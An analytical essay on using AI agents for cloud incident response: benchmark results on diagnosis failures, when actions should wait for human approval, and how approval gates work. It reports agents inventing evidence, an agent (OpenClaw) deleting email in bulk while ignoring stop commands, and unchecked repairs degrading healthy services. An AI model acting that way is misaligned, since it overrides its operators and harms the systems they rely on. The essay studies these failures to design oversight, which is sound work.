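An agent that cannot gather evidence does much worse. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian for *CloudIR-Bench*. They gave models only a written description of the symptoms, with no telemetry or tools. Graders checked 375 proposed root causes by hand and found 26.4% correct, but only seven were precise. In one incident, customers could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer,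 which distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer was "the backend service, API, or database", which covers most of the components that could fail.

The hand-graded models were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, all weaker than the current best models. In many cases their task was also nearly impossible, like diagnosing the payment incident from the wording of the alert. More worryingly, they declined to answer for lack of evidence only 16 times. Tran and colleagues count those 16 as incorrect, although an admission of ignorance is much more useful to an on-call engineer than an invented cause.

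Teams should also be careful about choosing an agent from a ranking. After auditing three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that engineers often treat the overall winner as the recommended choice for their own subsystem, where a different method may do better. A team could instead test agents by replaying its own past incidents. Google does this every night, and counts a proposed mitigation as correct only if it has the exact details, such as which version of which program to roll back.

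### How reasoning fails, and what a reviewer can see

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) studied reasoning by giving models ready-made alerts and a map of the system, so that errors in searching raw data would not obscure the results. The study ran six open-weight models through 48,000 simulated investigations, each with a single fault. GPT-5 then looked for reasoning failures in a sample of 3,073. The models are now old, so their accuracy matters less than the types of failure.

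Riddell and colleagues sort 16 failures into general errors, errors specific to root cause analysis, and procedural errors in how the agent conducts the investigation. Their definitions also suggest what a reviewer would need in order to notice each one:

| What the reviewer needs | General | Specific to root cause analysis | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis, with links to its evidence | Invented evidence; a cause that comes after its effect; an unsupported causal link; too little evidence; faulty logic | A misread metric; blaming one server without evidence that singles it out | Wrong arithmetic |
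| The full record of the investigation | Fixing on one explanation too early; contradicting itself | None | Ignoring later evidence; treating an imagined tool result as real; endless speculation; repeating steps without progress |
| Evidence that the agent left out | None | Blaming the service that reports the symptom; choosing evidence arbitrarily | None |

The division is rough, since an expert may spot from the diagnosis alone that the agent has blamed the wrong service. But links to the evidence help with many of these failures. If the agent claims that memory filled up before traffic rose, the engineer can open both graphs and compare the times.

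The failures most clearly associated with wrong answers are harder to see: fixing on one explanation too early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and ignoring later evidence. When any of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. A well-written summary may not reveal any of them. For example, an agent that decided at 14:21 that traffic was to blame could present accurate traffic graphs without mentioning that it never compared the two versions.

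Lu and colleagues found that missing checks were also common with newer models. They examined ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. In 68% of the Qwen failures and 54% of the Sonnet failures, the agent claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without testing the calls between them. It never compared the incident with a healthy period in 52% and 26% of the failures, respectively. An approval request should therefore show the reviewer which checks the agent skipped.

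Qwen's failures more often came from missing evidence, while Sonnet tended to find the evidence and misread it. In 86% of Sonnet's failures, it misunderstood which side of a call a measurement described. In the payment incident, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that checkout was slow because it recorded a slow call, when it was only waiting for payment. Such a diagnosis can include plenty of real evidence, which makes it more persuasive than one with obvious gaps.

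Some of these failures are preventable. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, an add-on that shows the agent what data is available before its first query, prompts it to look for commonly missed evidence, and has it check its draft conclusion. Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In the tests where they tracked individual failures, the share of investigations with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. But agents misread which side a measurement described at least as often as before. Engineers who know what the measurements mean may still be needed to catch this kind of mistake.

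### What read-only help achieves at Google

A diagnosis can save time even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as engineers can check it quickly. Google's Incident Hypothesis feature suggests a probable cause and a way to verify it, drawing on current anomalies, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents. In A/B tests, which compare results with and without the feature, it cut mean time to mitigate by 10%. This is good evidence that the feature caused the improvement, although Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report the number of incidents or a margin of error.

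The cut of about 44% for incidents supported by Google's investigation dashboards is much harder to interpret, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe no controlled comparison. The dashboards run automated checks from more than a hundred "troubleshooters", which product teams have built for their own services. Teams probably build troubleshooters for the kinds of failure they understand best, so supported incidents may be easier to resolve even without the dashboards. The dashboards' anomaly detection also increased the number of findings by 195%, but more findings do not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses.

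The dashboards may well help more than the hypotheses, since they give engineers a wider range of evidence. But a team predicting the benefit of adding a read-only agent should start from the 10%. That figure probably already includes the time engineers lost to wrong leads, because the average also covers incidents that a bad hypothesis prolonged. It does not measure how often the hypotheses were right, or how often engineers accepted a wrong one because a machine had suggested it.

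## Which actions should wait for a human

By 14:30, the agent investigating the payment incident has enough evidence to propose rolling back the new release. If it waits for the on-call engineer's approval, checkout stays slow for another few minutes and more customers abandon their orders. If it acts without approval and the diagnosis is wrong, it has replaced a working release during an outage. Every write action involves this trade-off, but wrongly deleting a database does far more harm than wrongly restarting one server.

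### Properties of the action and of the incident

Six properties largely determine whether an action should wait for a human. Reversibility and blast radius depend mostly on the action itself. Novelty, the quality of the evidence, the current state of the system and the harm a delay would cause depend on the incident, so they can change from one request to the next.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual article about automation in software security, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion, because a mistake that people can undo wastes time and money but does no lasting harm. However, reversing an action is different from recovering from it. Nobody can undo a restart, since the requests in progress and the contents of memory are lost, but the server is usually working again within a minute or so. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues,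 2026) scores kinds of action from 0 to 1 by how easily an operator can reverse them, giving a restart 0.10 and a configuration rollback 0.90. A team that relied on these scores alone would require approval for restarts but not for configuration rollbacks. A better test is how quickly and completely the service would recover if the action turned out to be a mistake.

Blast radius is how much of the system, and how many users, a wrong action could harm. Cai and colleagues estimate it by simulating the action on a replica of the system and adding up the effects on every service within three steps of the target:

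*blast radius = sum of (a service's traffic × the share of the simulated time for which the action degrades it)*

The estimate can only include services on the dependency map, but it is still useful because blast radius is easy to underestimate. When Cai and colleagues let a model repair a memory leak without any checks, the restart it performed caused problems that spread through three other services, and 35% of the previously healthy services got worse.

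An incident is novel if it doesn't match any kind for which the team has a tested response. Novelty matters because an agent's record on familiar incidents is a poor guide to how it will handle a new kind. Novel incidents can also be hard to recognise, since a new fault may produce the same symptom as an old one, such as a slow checkout.

The evidence should rule out the explanations under which the action would do harm. For the rollback, comparing memory use by software version does this, but averaging it over all 20 payment servers does not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether anything other than the acting model can check the result. A latency monitor would soon detect a failed restart, but not a configuration change that had begun charging some customers the wrong tax. The paper also considers whether outsiders can influence what the agent reads, as with the customer's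 delivery note that ends up in an error log.

The current state of the system includes its spare capacity, other faults, and repairs that people or other agents have already begun. Restarting one payment server is harmless when the other 19 can carry its traffic, but if those 19 are all close to running out of memory, the extra load could crash one of them.

The harm from waiting depends on how much damage the outage does each minute and whether it is getting worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. If the payment servers will fail in three minutes and a proper review takes five, approval isn't a real option, and the team has to choose between bounded autonomy and not automating the action. But urgency does not make a dangerous action safer. Often the agent can gain time with a smaller action, such as restarting the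 fullest payment server while the engineer reviews the rollback.

### Eight actions, from reading a log to deleting a database

The defaults below are examples and assume the payment team trusts its agent with a few limited actions. Another team could reasonably be stricter.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Blast radius | Default | What would change the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | There is nothing to undo | None, unless the query is very large | Proceed | The logging system is itself struggling |
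| Turn on detailed logging for one server | Turn it off again | One server | Proceed, with an automatic time limit | The server is already overloaded |
| Restart one payment server | It returns within a minute or so, without its memory contents | One server, and those that take over its traffic | Proceed, one server at a time | The other servers have no spare capacity |
| Add payment servers | Remove them | Usually small, but each new server also uses the database | Proceed, up to a fixed number | The database is near its limit |
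| Move traffic out of one data centre | Move it back | Every data centre that receives the traffic | Proceed at quiet times | Traffic is near its peak |
| Roll back the payment release | Deploy it again, unless it changed the database | All payments | Wait | A standing policy covers this kind of release |
| Fail over the payment database to its standby copy | Reversal is slow, and the company may lose recent payments | All payments, and the accounts that depend on them | Wait | Nothing during the incident |
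| Delete a database | Only a backup can restore it | Everything that uses the data | The agent may not do it | Nothing |

The rollback waits for a human even though the team can usually reverse it, because it affects every payment and could remove a security fix. The restart is, strictly speaking, harder to reverse, but it affects far fewer people.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, also varies its rules by environment. Agents may read anything without asking. They may make most changes freely in development, must notify people of changes in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), and need approval in production. They may delete things in development or staging with approval, but never in production. These rules are stricter than the table, since even a single restart in production needs approval. That makes sense for a framework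 designed to contain agents that attackers may have hijacked, but it would slow routine repairs.

Some actions should stay with people even though they look small. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets only people change the limits on an agent's actions or decide to disable a control. For instance, silencing the latency alert is easy to reverse and does no direct harm, but it would make the payment incident appear to be over. An agent whose success depends on the alert clearing should not be able to silence it.

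### A rule for the cases in between

It is easy to decide about reading a log or deleting a database. For actions in between, a team can compare the harm that an approval gate prevents with the cost of waiting. The rule below is an original illustration with invented dollar amounts, not an industry standard. It uses six quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the proposed action is sound
- *r*: the chance that the reviewer stops an unsound action
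- *L*: the loss that an unsound action would cause
- *d*: the minutes spent waiting for a decision
- *c*: the cost of the outage per minute
- *h*: the cost of the reviewer's attention

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss from unsound actions is *(1 − p) × L*. With a gate, only the unsound actions that the reviewer misses get through, so the expected loss falls to *(1 − p) × (1 − r) × L*. The difference between the two is what the gate saves. The agent should ask when the saving is greater than the cost of asking:

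*(1 − p) × r × L > d × c + h*

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), the reviewer catches 60% of unsound actions (*r* = 0.6) and takes five minutes to decide, and the outage costs $200 a minute. For now, this example ignores the cost of the reviewer's attention (*h* = 0). Asking the reviewer then costs 5 × $200 = $1,000.

A mistaken restart of one server might cost $500. The gate would save 0.1 × 0.6 × $500 = $30, far less than $1,000, so the restart proceeds. A mistaken database failover might cost $500,000. The gate would save 0.1 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $30,000, so the failover waits. With these numbers, the gate would save $1,000 when a mistake costs about $16,700.

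The reviewer's vigilance matters as much as the agent's accuracy. If *r* falls to 0.02 because the engineer approves nearly everything, the failover gate saves only 0.1 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $1,000 and just breaks even. It delays every repair but stops almost no mistakes. A team therefore needs to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes rather than assume that approval protects it.

The rule also has the uncomfortable effect of giving the agent the most freedom when nobody is watching. Suppose an action could cause a $30,000 loss and the gate saves $1,800. During the day, when the wait is five minutes, the agent should ask. At 3 a.m., if the engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in, asking costs $4,000, so the agent should go ahead. A team that dislikes this result could pay for faster cover at night, which makes more sense than ignoring the cost of the delay.

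### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows *p* for a given incident. An agent's own confidence is a poor estimate unless the team has checked its calibration, and benchmarks give only a rough one. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) had agents diagnose and repair 90 simulated failures in running systems. Depending on the agent, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the best configuration passed 64.3% of tests on 20 incident tasks. Not every failed repair does harm, though. The failures in *Incident-Arena* include repairs that broke something else and incomplete repairs, which may only waste time.

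Often *p* doesn't need to be exact. With the other numbers unchanged, the restart should proceed even if the agent is always wrong, because the gate could then save at most $300. The failover should wait unless the agent is right more than about 99.7% of the time. The uncertainty matters most for actions between these two. If an action could lose $20,000, the agent should ask a human when it is right 90% of the time but proceed when it is right 92% of the time, and few teams have enough similar incidents to tell those two rates apart. Asking is safer then, because the two options cost about the same on average but a mistake can be much worse than a delay.

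Irreversible losses are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent that wants to delete an old database is right 99.99% of the time, and a mistake would cost $10 million. The gate would save 0.0001 × 0.6 × $10 million = $600 on average, so under the rule the agent should delete the database without asking. But if the company loses its payment records and goes bankrupt, the time saved on earlier deletions can't make up for it. The average is a reasonable guide only when the company could survive the worst outcome. Otherwise, a fixed prohibition or mandatory approval should override the calculation.

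The rule also ignores good repairs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an earlier expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It counts both misses and false alarms, for the person as well as the machine. Approval needs the same treatment. If the reviewer rejects a sound repair with probability *f*, and each such rejection costs *W*, the rule becomes:

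*(1 − p) × r × L > d × c + h + p × f × W*

Suppose the engineer rejects one sound repair in ten, and each rejection prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, which costs $4,000. This adds 0.9 × 0.1 × $4,000 = $360 to the cost of asking. The failover should still wait for approval, but the action that could lose $20,000 no longer should, because the gate saves $1,200 and now costs $1,360. A very suspicious reviewer may catch more bad actions but still make the gate less worthwhile by rejecting too many sound ones.

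### Why a fixed list is not enough

A team could decide in advance which actions need human approval and give the agent a list. The list would be easy to enforce and audit, but it would be wrong whenever conditions differed from those the team had in mind. For example, permission to restart one payment server is sensible for a single restart, but an agent that used it 12 times in a minute could take down most of the service without breaking any rule.

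Google therefore evaluates the risk of each action when the agent requests it. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the evaluation is based on deployments in progress, the remaining error budget, other active incidents and the time of day. They give the example of draining a cell, which means removing one group of servers from the load balancer so that it receives no more traffic. Draining a cell is low-risk on a normal day but can be high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining cells may have no room for the extra traffic.

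When the risk has risen, Google's control software sends the agent's request to an engineer, even if the agent has standing permission to drain the cell. The software also checks that enough capacity is available and limits the rate of such actions across the whole system, which deals with the repeated restarts. In a shorter article, Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, describe how Google labels past incidents with risk categories that agents can consult before they apply a mitigation.

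This is better than a fixed list, but conditions worsen most during large outages, so an automatic check will send engineers more requests just when they have less time to read them. In the decision rule, the possible loss goes up, but so do the waiting time and the cost per minute, while the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake probably goes down. A team could prepare by adding reviewers during major incidents or by having the agent stop proposing low-value actions.

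Google does not explain how it calculates its risk score, but Cai and colleagues do. Their system, GuardedAct, combines blast radius and reversibility:

*rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the options) × (1 − reversibility)*

The action runs automatically if the result is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. The formula has two weaknesses. A configuration rollback has a reversibility of 0.90 and so always scores at least 0.9, which means it never waits for a person, however many services it might disrupt. The formula also compares each action only with the other options in the same incident, so a restart that is the only option scores 0.10 and waits, even if it would barely affect anyone. An absolute limit on blast radius would fix both problems.

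Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct in 500 trials on a small social-network application, with a model of roughly GPT-4's ability. When the model acted without checks, the system recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs harmed 25.6% of previously healthy services. Restricting the model to five kinds of action raised recovery to 78% and cut the harm to 14.2%. Adding the simulation and the gate raised recovery to 87.4% and cut the harm to 5.2%, but sent 35% of actions to people. More than half of the reduction in harm came from the short list of permitted actions, which is much easier to build than a simulator.

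Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but human interventions rose from 5% to 80% and the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%. The trade-off is plausible, but the numbers are probably too favourable to asking a human. Average recovery with the gate took only 61 seconds, although people reviewed more than a third of the actions, so the trials can hardly have included a realistic wait for an engineer.

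### Should agents respond first?

So far, the question has been whether an agent should ask before taking a particular action. In August 2026, two engineers disagreed publicly about the broader question of whether an agent should handle an incident before any person knows about it.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that the on-call system exists to ration human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss small problems until these become large ones. Agents could investigate far more alerts than engineers can, close the false ones, fix what they can, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Tane founded a company that builds such software and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

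The proposal is less radical than its title suggests. Tane wants most investigations to end in a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, so a person still approves many of the repairs. The suggested first step is a read-only trial in which an agent gets access to the telemetry behind one noisy alert and posts its findings for two weeks, while the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent had missed. The disagreement is over the automated fixes that Tane's design also includes.

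Replying a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many incidents by themselves, but expects that one day they will face a complex incident they can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. In this scenario, people join only after several failed attempts. They then have to understand the original fault, the effects of the agents' changes, and the agents' behaviour, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

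The argument rests on the general point that a control system has to be complex to cope with many different situations, but the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict. Hochstein blames unexpected behaviour in automation for some of the worst failures of complex systems, citing the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. More capable models might not help, since they could be even less predictable to the people who work with them. This is a prediction, and Hochstein does not describe an infrastructure incident in which it has already happened.

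The main disagreement is about whether an agent can tell, before it acts, that it can't handle an incident. Clark and colleagues' results are discouraging for Tane. They compared problems from older benchmarks with 13 new ones, such as hardware faults and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger has gone. On the new problems, the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure fell from 63.7% to 17.9% for Stratus, from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code, and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex. But with unrelated background disturbances added, Claude Code's share fell only from 52.0% to 48.7%, which suggests that 13 problems are too few for precise estimates.

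In one new SREGym problem, reads from a disk failed intermittently. The agents attributed the failures to the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. They also tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault because it did not fit that explanation. SREGym gives agents no way to page anyone, so it does not directly test whether they would ask for help. But an agent that mistakes a failing disk for an ordinary software bug has no reason to classify the incident as novel. A rule that agents must page a person for novel incidents is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent alone decides what counts as novel.

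Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, come closer to testing Hochstein's fear. They injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with around six active at a time, and invoked an agent every two minutes. They compared the harm to users with that in an identical run in which nobody intervened. A score of 100% means the agent made no difference, and a higher score means it made things worse.

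The results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%, where anything above 100% is worse for users than doing nothing. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of nine agent designs left users worse off. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, and by less than one percentage point. One design scored 150.5% with Kimi and 93.5% with Luna, so the same design can help or harm depending on the model. A fixed runbook with no language model also left users worse off, scoring 111.0%.

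These figures should be treated with caution because Tian and colleagues deliberately created far more faults than a normal hour would bring, and they used inexpensive models. Each score is the average of only three runs, one per application. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, so some of the differences in harm to users could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include engineers, so it could not test what happens when they arrive late.

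Research on other kinds of automation supports that part of Hochstein's argument. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes how operators who take over from failed automation can be slower or less accurate than if they had been doing the task by hand all along. It cites a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance after a failure. The same team could therefore see Tane's gains across many ordinary incidents and Hochstein's losses in a few bad ones.

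Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an arrangement between the two positions. For several months, Claude has been the first responder when the company's systems for testing and deploying code fail. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of software on or off) that someone had enabled that morning. Claude advised that it would be safe to turn the flag back off, an engineer asked a colleague to do so, and Claude confirmed the recovery three minutes later. Most of Claude's fixes are code changes that the on-call engineer reviews and merges.

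The team can write measurable conditions for paging, for example that errors have exceeded 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment. When one is met, Claude has to page someone even if it considers the incident routine. A separate agent, however, can turn feature flags up or down automatically. It uses the permissions of the engineer who built it, which Google's rules on agent identity would not allow. The account is Anthropic's description of its own product, and a failed test system mostly inconveniences the company's engineers rather than its customers.

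It therefore seems reasonable to let agents investigate first, since a read-only investigation is very unlikely to cause the incident that Hochstein describes. Letting them act first is defensible for small, recoverable actions, provided that something other than the agent's judgement brings in a person when those actions fail. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a circuit breaker for this purpose. This software cuts off the agent and hands the incident to a person if repairs to the same component fail repeatedly, or if a change does not improve the measurement that prompted it.

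The number of repair attempts seems to be a useful warning sign in Clark and colleagues' data. Without background disturbances, Stratus made an average of 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.88 when it was right. But a strict limit on attempts could prevent some successful repairs, because Stratus still repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, partly by trying again. A team could page the on-call engineer after the first failed repair and block further changes after the second. The agent could still investigate, and the engineer would arrive when there was only one failed change to understand.

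## How an approval request works, from proposal to decision

Suppose the payment team requires human approval for rollbacks. It would be a poor safeguard for the agent to post "Shall I roll back the release?" in a chat channel and act on the first yes. The engineer who answered might not know which servers the agent meant, a colleague might change the release before the agent acted, and nothing would stop the agent from going ahead without an answer.

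An approval gate outside the model still holds an action when the model loses its instruction to wait. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to an email account and instructed it to suggest deletions but take no action until told to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It carried on through repeated stop commands until the researcher ended the process by hand.

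### The gate, step by step

The procedure below combines features of existing products with a few extra checks.

1. The agent submits a typed action, which is a record with fixed fields for the operation, the target and the parameters. A rollback of 12 named servers from one version to another fits such a record. A free-form command could do almost anything.
2. A service outside the model checks the request against policy. It confirms which agent is asking and whether that agent may ever perform this operation on this target, and it rejects anything that the policy does not explicitly allow.
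3. The service performs a dry run and attaches the result, so that the reviewer does not depend on the agent's description of what will change.
4. The service saves the request and the state of the investigation, and the agent pauses.
5. The service sends the request to a named person with the authority to approve it, and sets a deadline.
6. The person approves or denies the request. The service records who decided and when, and ties an approval to a fingerprint of the request (a short code computed from its contents). If anyone changes even one parameter, the fingerprint no longer matches.
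7. Just before execution, the service checks the preconditions again. If they still hold, it issues credentials that work once, for this operation only. Otherwise the approval lapses and the agent has to submit a new request.

As a single condition, this is:

*run only if: permitted AND approved by an authorised person AND unchanged AND unexpired AND unused AND preconditions still true*

AWS Greenlight, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in preview in December 2026, carries out the policy check in step 2. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies access by default and works outside the software that runs the agent, so the agent cannot change or bypass the rules. A language model drafts the rules from material such as a company's runbooks, and a program uses mathematical logic to check the rules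 for conflicts. Before accepting a rule, people can see which of the agent's past calls it would have blocked.

Saving the state matters because an engineer may take an hour to answer, and the program running the agent may restart in the meantime. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the manual for an open-source toolkit, describes a pause before each tool call and a separate component that stores the state between requests. The service also needs to match each answer to the right question. In AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the record of a decision has fields for the approval request, the paused tool call and the point at which to resume. When two requests are pending, these fields prevent approval of one from releasing the tool call paused for the other.

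The second check of the preconditions detects changes made while the request waits. For example, the faulty payment release might be version 5.3, and at 14:30 the agent might ask to "go back to the previous version", meaning 5.2. At 14:36 a colleague releases 5.4, which fixes the cache, and at 14:38 the on-call engineer approves the agent's request. The previous version is now 5.3, so the agent would reinstall the faulty release. Naming the exact versions in the request prevents this, and the second check stops the rollback altogether because the service is no longer running the version described in the request.

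This check is easy to leave out. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial from the monitoring software company Elastic, gives a sample workflow that goes straight from approval to action. The whole run is limited to 30 minutes, so an engineer could approve an action based on evidence that is almost half an hour old. The sample only simulates a repair, but Elastic suggests that teams replace this with a real repair and leave the rest unchanged.

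Elastic recommends that the agent pause for approval immediately before the first step that increases the impact on the service. This is sound advice, because pausing before the agent gathers evidence wastes the engineer's time, and after the repair the engineer can only ratify what has already happened.

### A complete request for the payment rollback

Elastic recommends that a request include five things, in this order: the decision the reviewer is making, the telemetry that supports the proposal, the action's target and parameters, its expected effect and blast radius, and what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. The request below also includes the rival explanations and a way to undo the change. Each number beginning with E would link to a saved query that the engineer can rerun.

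| Part | What the on-call engineer sees at 14:30 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Roll back the payment service from 5.3 to 5.2? |
| Exact change | Stop the rollout of 5.3, then replace it with 5.2 on the 12 servers that run it, two at a time. Change nothing else. |
| Diagnosis | Version 5.3 is filling the servers' memory, which slows payment calls. The agent does not yet know what is filling it. |
| Evidence | Payment calls from checkout average 900 milliseconds, compared with 60 at this time yesterday (E1). Servers on 5.3 use 91% of their memory, and servers on 5.2 use 47% (E2). Both groups have the same hardware and receive the same load (E3). |
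| Rival explanations | *Slow database:* contradicted, since database calls take their usual time (E4). *Heavy customer traffic:* contradicted, since servers on 5.2 cope with the same load (E2) and checkout's retries account for the extra requests (E5). |
| Not checked | The code changes in 5.3, and the contents of any server's memory |
| Dry run | 12 servers change version in six pairs, over about 12 minutes. The database and configuration stay the same. |
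| Predicted effect | Payment calls return to under 100 milliseconds within 15 minutes of the start. |
| Blast radius | Two of 20 servers, or about 10% of payments, if the first pair fails. All payments, if the rollback continues despite a fault. |
| What the rollback removes | The new cache and a correction to refund receipts, but no security fixes. It also erases the memory contents that developers could use to find the fault. |
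| Undo plan | Deploy 5.3 again, two servers at a time, in about 12 minutes. |
| If you deny or do not answer | The rollback does not run. Payments stay slow, and the fullest servers could run out of memory by about 15:00. |
| Deadline | The request goes to the backup engineer as well at 14:35 and expires at 14:45. |

The dry run deserves more trust than the predicted effect. The deployment system can establish that 12 servers will change version, but only the agent's diagnosis supports the claim that payments will then speed up. An engineer who has only a minute to check the request should therefore open E2. The row on unchecked evidence is useful too, even if it may look like a weakness in the agent's case, because a developer on the team might already know what changed in 5.3 and be able to resolve the question immediately.

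Microsoft gives a much shorter sample request in the documentation for Azure SRE Agent, its agent for operating services on the Azure cloud. At 3:47 a.m. the agent reports that a server application's memory use has reached 94% after climbing since 1:30, that there were no recent deployments, and that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It recommends another restart and provides buttons to approve or deny it.

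An engineer who has just woken up can read this quickly. But the sample doesn't include any rival explanations, or a warning that memory may well fill up again if the cause is a leak. If memory use climbs again after a restart, that is a fairly good sign of a leak. In the sample, the agent declares the incident resolved when memory falls to 42%. Adding a line about what the restart wouldn't fix would prompt the engineer to ask for a longer investigation in the morning.

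### Denials, edits and silence

If the engineer denies the request, the service should record the decision and run nothing, as Elastic's workflow does. It should also ask for a reason, because "the diagnosis is wrong" and "wait until the sale ends" call for different next steps. The agent can keep investigating, but it should not be able to resubmit the same action without new evidence, or it could keep asking until the engineer gives in. The service also has to recognise the same action in another form. For example, releasing a copy of 5.2 as 5.5 would have the same effect as the rollback the engineer refused.

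An engineer might instead want to try the rollback on two servers first. This changes the action and its predicted effect, since ten servers would still be leaking, so the edited request should go back through the policy check and the dry run before anyone approves it. Frequent edits are also a sign that the agent's proposals are poor. Elastic suggests tracking edits and denials, and considers a request too vague if the reviewer has to type in the server names.

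A request that nobody answers is harder to handle. The pause in Elastic's software has no time limit by default, so a request can wait indefinitely unless the team sets a limit for the whole run. Elastic advises choosing a limit that suits the action, perhaps minutes for moving traffic during an outage and hours for planned maintenance, and never treating silence as approval. The approval step in an older AWS automation service has an adjustable time limit, and it also specifies who may approve and the minimum number of approvals. In AWS's example, the limit is 1,000 seconds, and the automation aborts if the step fails.

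An agent that does not treat silence as approval does no new harm, but customers keep abandoning their orders while it waits. The service therefore needs one time limit for finding another approver and a later one for cancelling the request. In the payment example, the backup engineer gets the request after five minutes, and it expires ten minutes after that. While waiting, the agent can use any bounded autonomy it has. Once the request has expired, the agent can collect fresh evidence and ask again. If requests often expire at night, the team should change the rota or authorise certain actions in advance, rather than let the system approve requests automatically when nobody responds.

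Paused requests also pile up. Elastic warns that a safe pause can become "an invisible backlog" and recommends a list of pending decisions with their age, owner, severity and target. In a large outage, several pending requests may concern the same servers. If an engineer approves one, the service should repeat the dry runs for the others, because the system they described is about to change.

### What a single approval covers

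In the payment request, one approval covers one rollback on 12 servers. It could cover much less or much more.

| Unit of approval | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | Replace 5.3 with 5.2 on two named servers. | The engineer answers six requests for one rollback and may stop reading them. |
| A whole plan | Stop the rollout, roll back 12 servers, then limit checkout's retries. | The first steps change the system, and the later ones no longer suit it. |
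| A class of actions | Roll back any payment release less than a day old. | The approval covers cases that nobody had in mind. |
| An outcome | Bring payment calls back under 100 milliseconds. | The agent reaches the target by harmful means, such as turning away half the customers. |

Approving a plan in stages seems the best default for an incident. The engineer sees the whole plan in advance, and the approval gate can still stop it between steps if something unexpected happens. AWS's *Document history* shows that documentation was added on December 2, 2026 for running its operations agent's mitigation plans one stage at a time, including steps that people complete by hand.

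Class approvals are convenient, but easy to grant by accident. The Strands toolkit has an optional "trust" response, which approves the current tool call and every later call to the same tool in that session. Its manual uses the example of a file-deletion tool. An engineer who gives this response when the agent asks to delete some old logs also approves the deletion of any other files with that tool later in the session. Developers can make particular tools ineligible for trust, and should probably do so for any tool that writes to production. AWS's record of an approval gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels. A tired engineer will be tempted to choose the second, so the request should state exactly what else it covers.

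An outcome is closest to what the engineer wants. Huang points to software tools that ask users to approve a desired end state before an agent writes any code, and to a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should delegate a task unless a machine can verify the outcome. For infrastructure, a target like 100 milliseconds is easy to verify but far too loose on its own, because there are many bad ways to reach it. It works better when added to a staged plan, where the engineer approves both the steps and the result they should produce, and the service stops if a stage makes that result less likely.

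### When reasonable approvals add up to a bad result

Suppose the payment service needs at least 14 of its 20 servers to carry the current traffic, and the agent makes these requests over ten minutes:

| Request | Servers it takes out of service | Servers left if all requests overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside servers so that developers can inspect their memory | 3 | 17 |
| Restart the fullest servers | 2 | 15 |
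| Start the rollback with the first pair | 2 | 13 |

Each request is sensible, and each dry run looks safe if it assumes that the other servers are working. But if the engineer approves all three, the payment service has 13 servers doing the work of 14, which nobody decided on. The servers slow down, and checkout's retries could then overload them completely.

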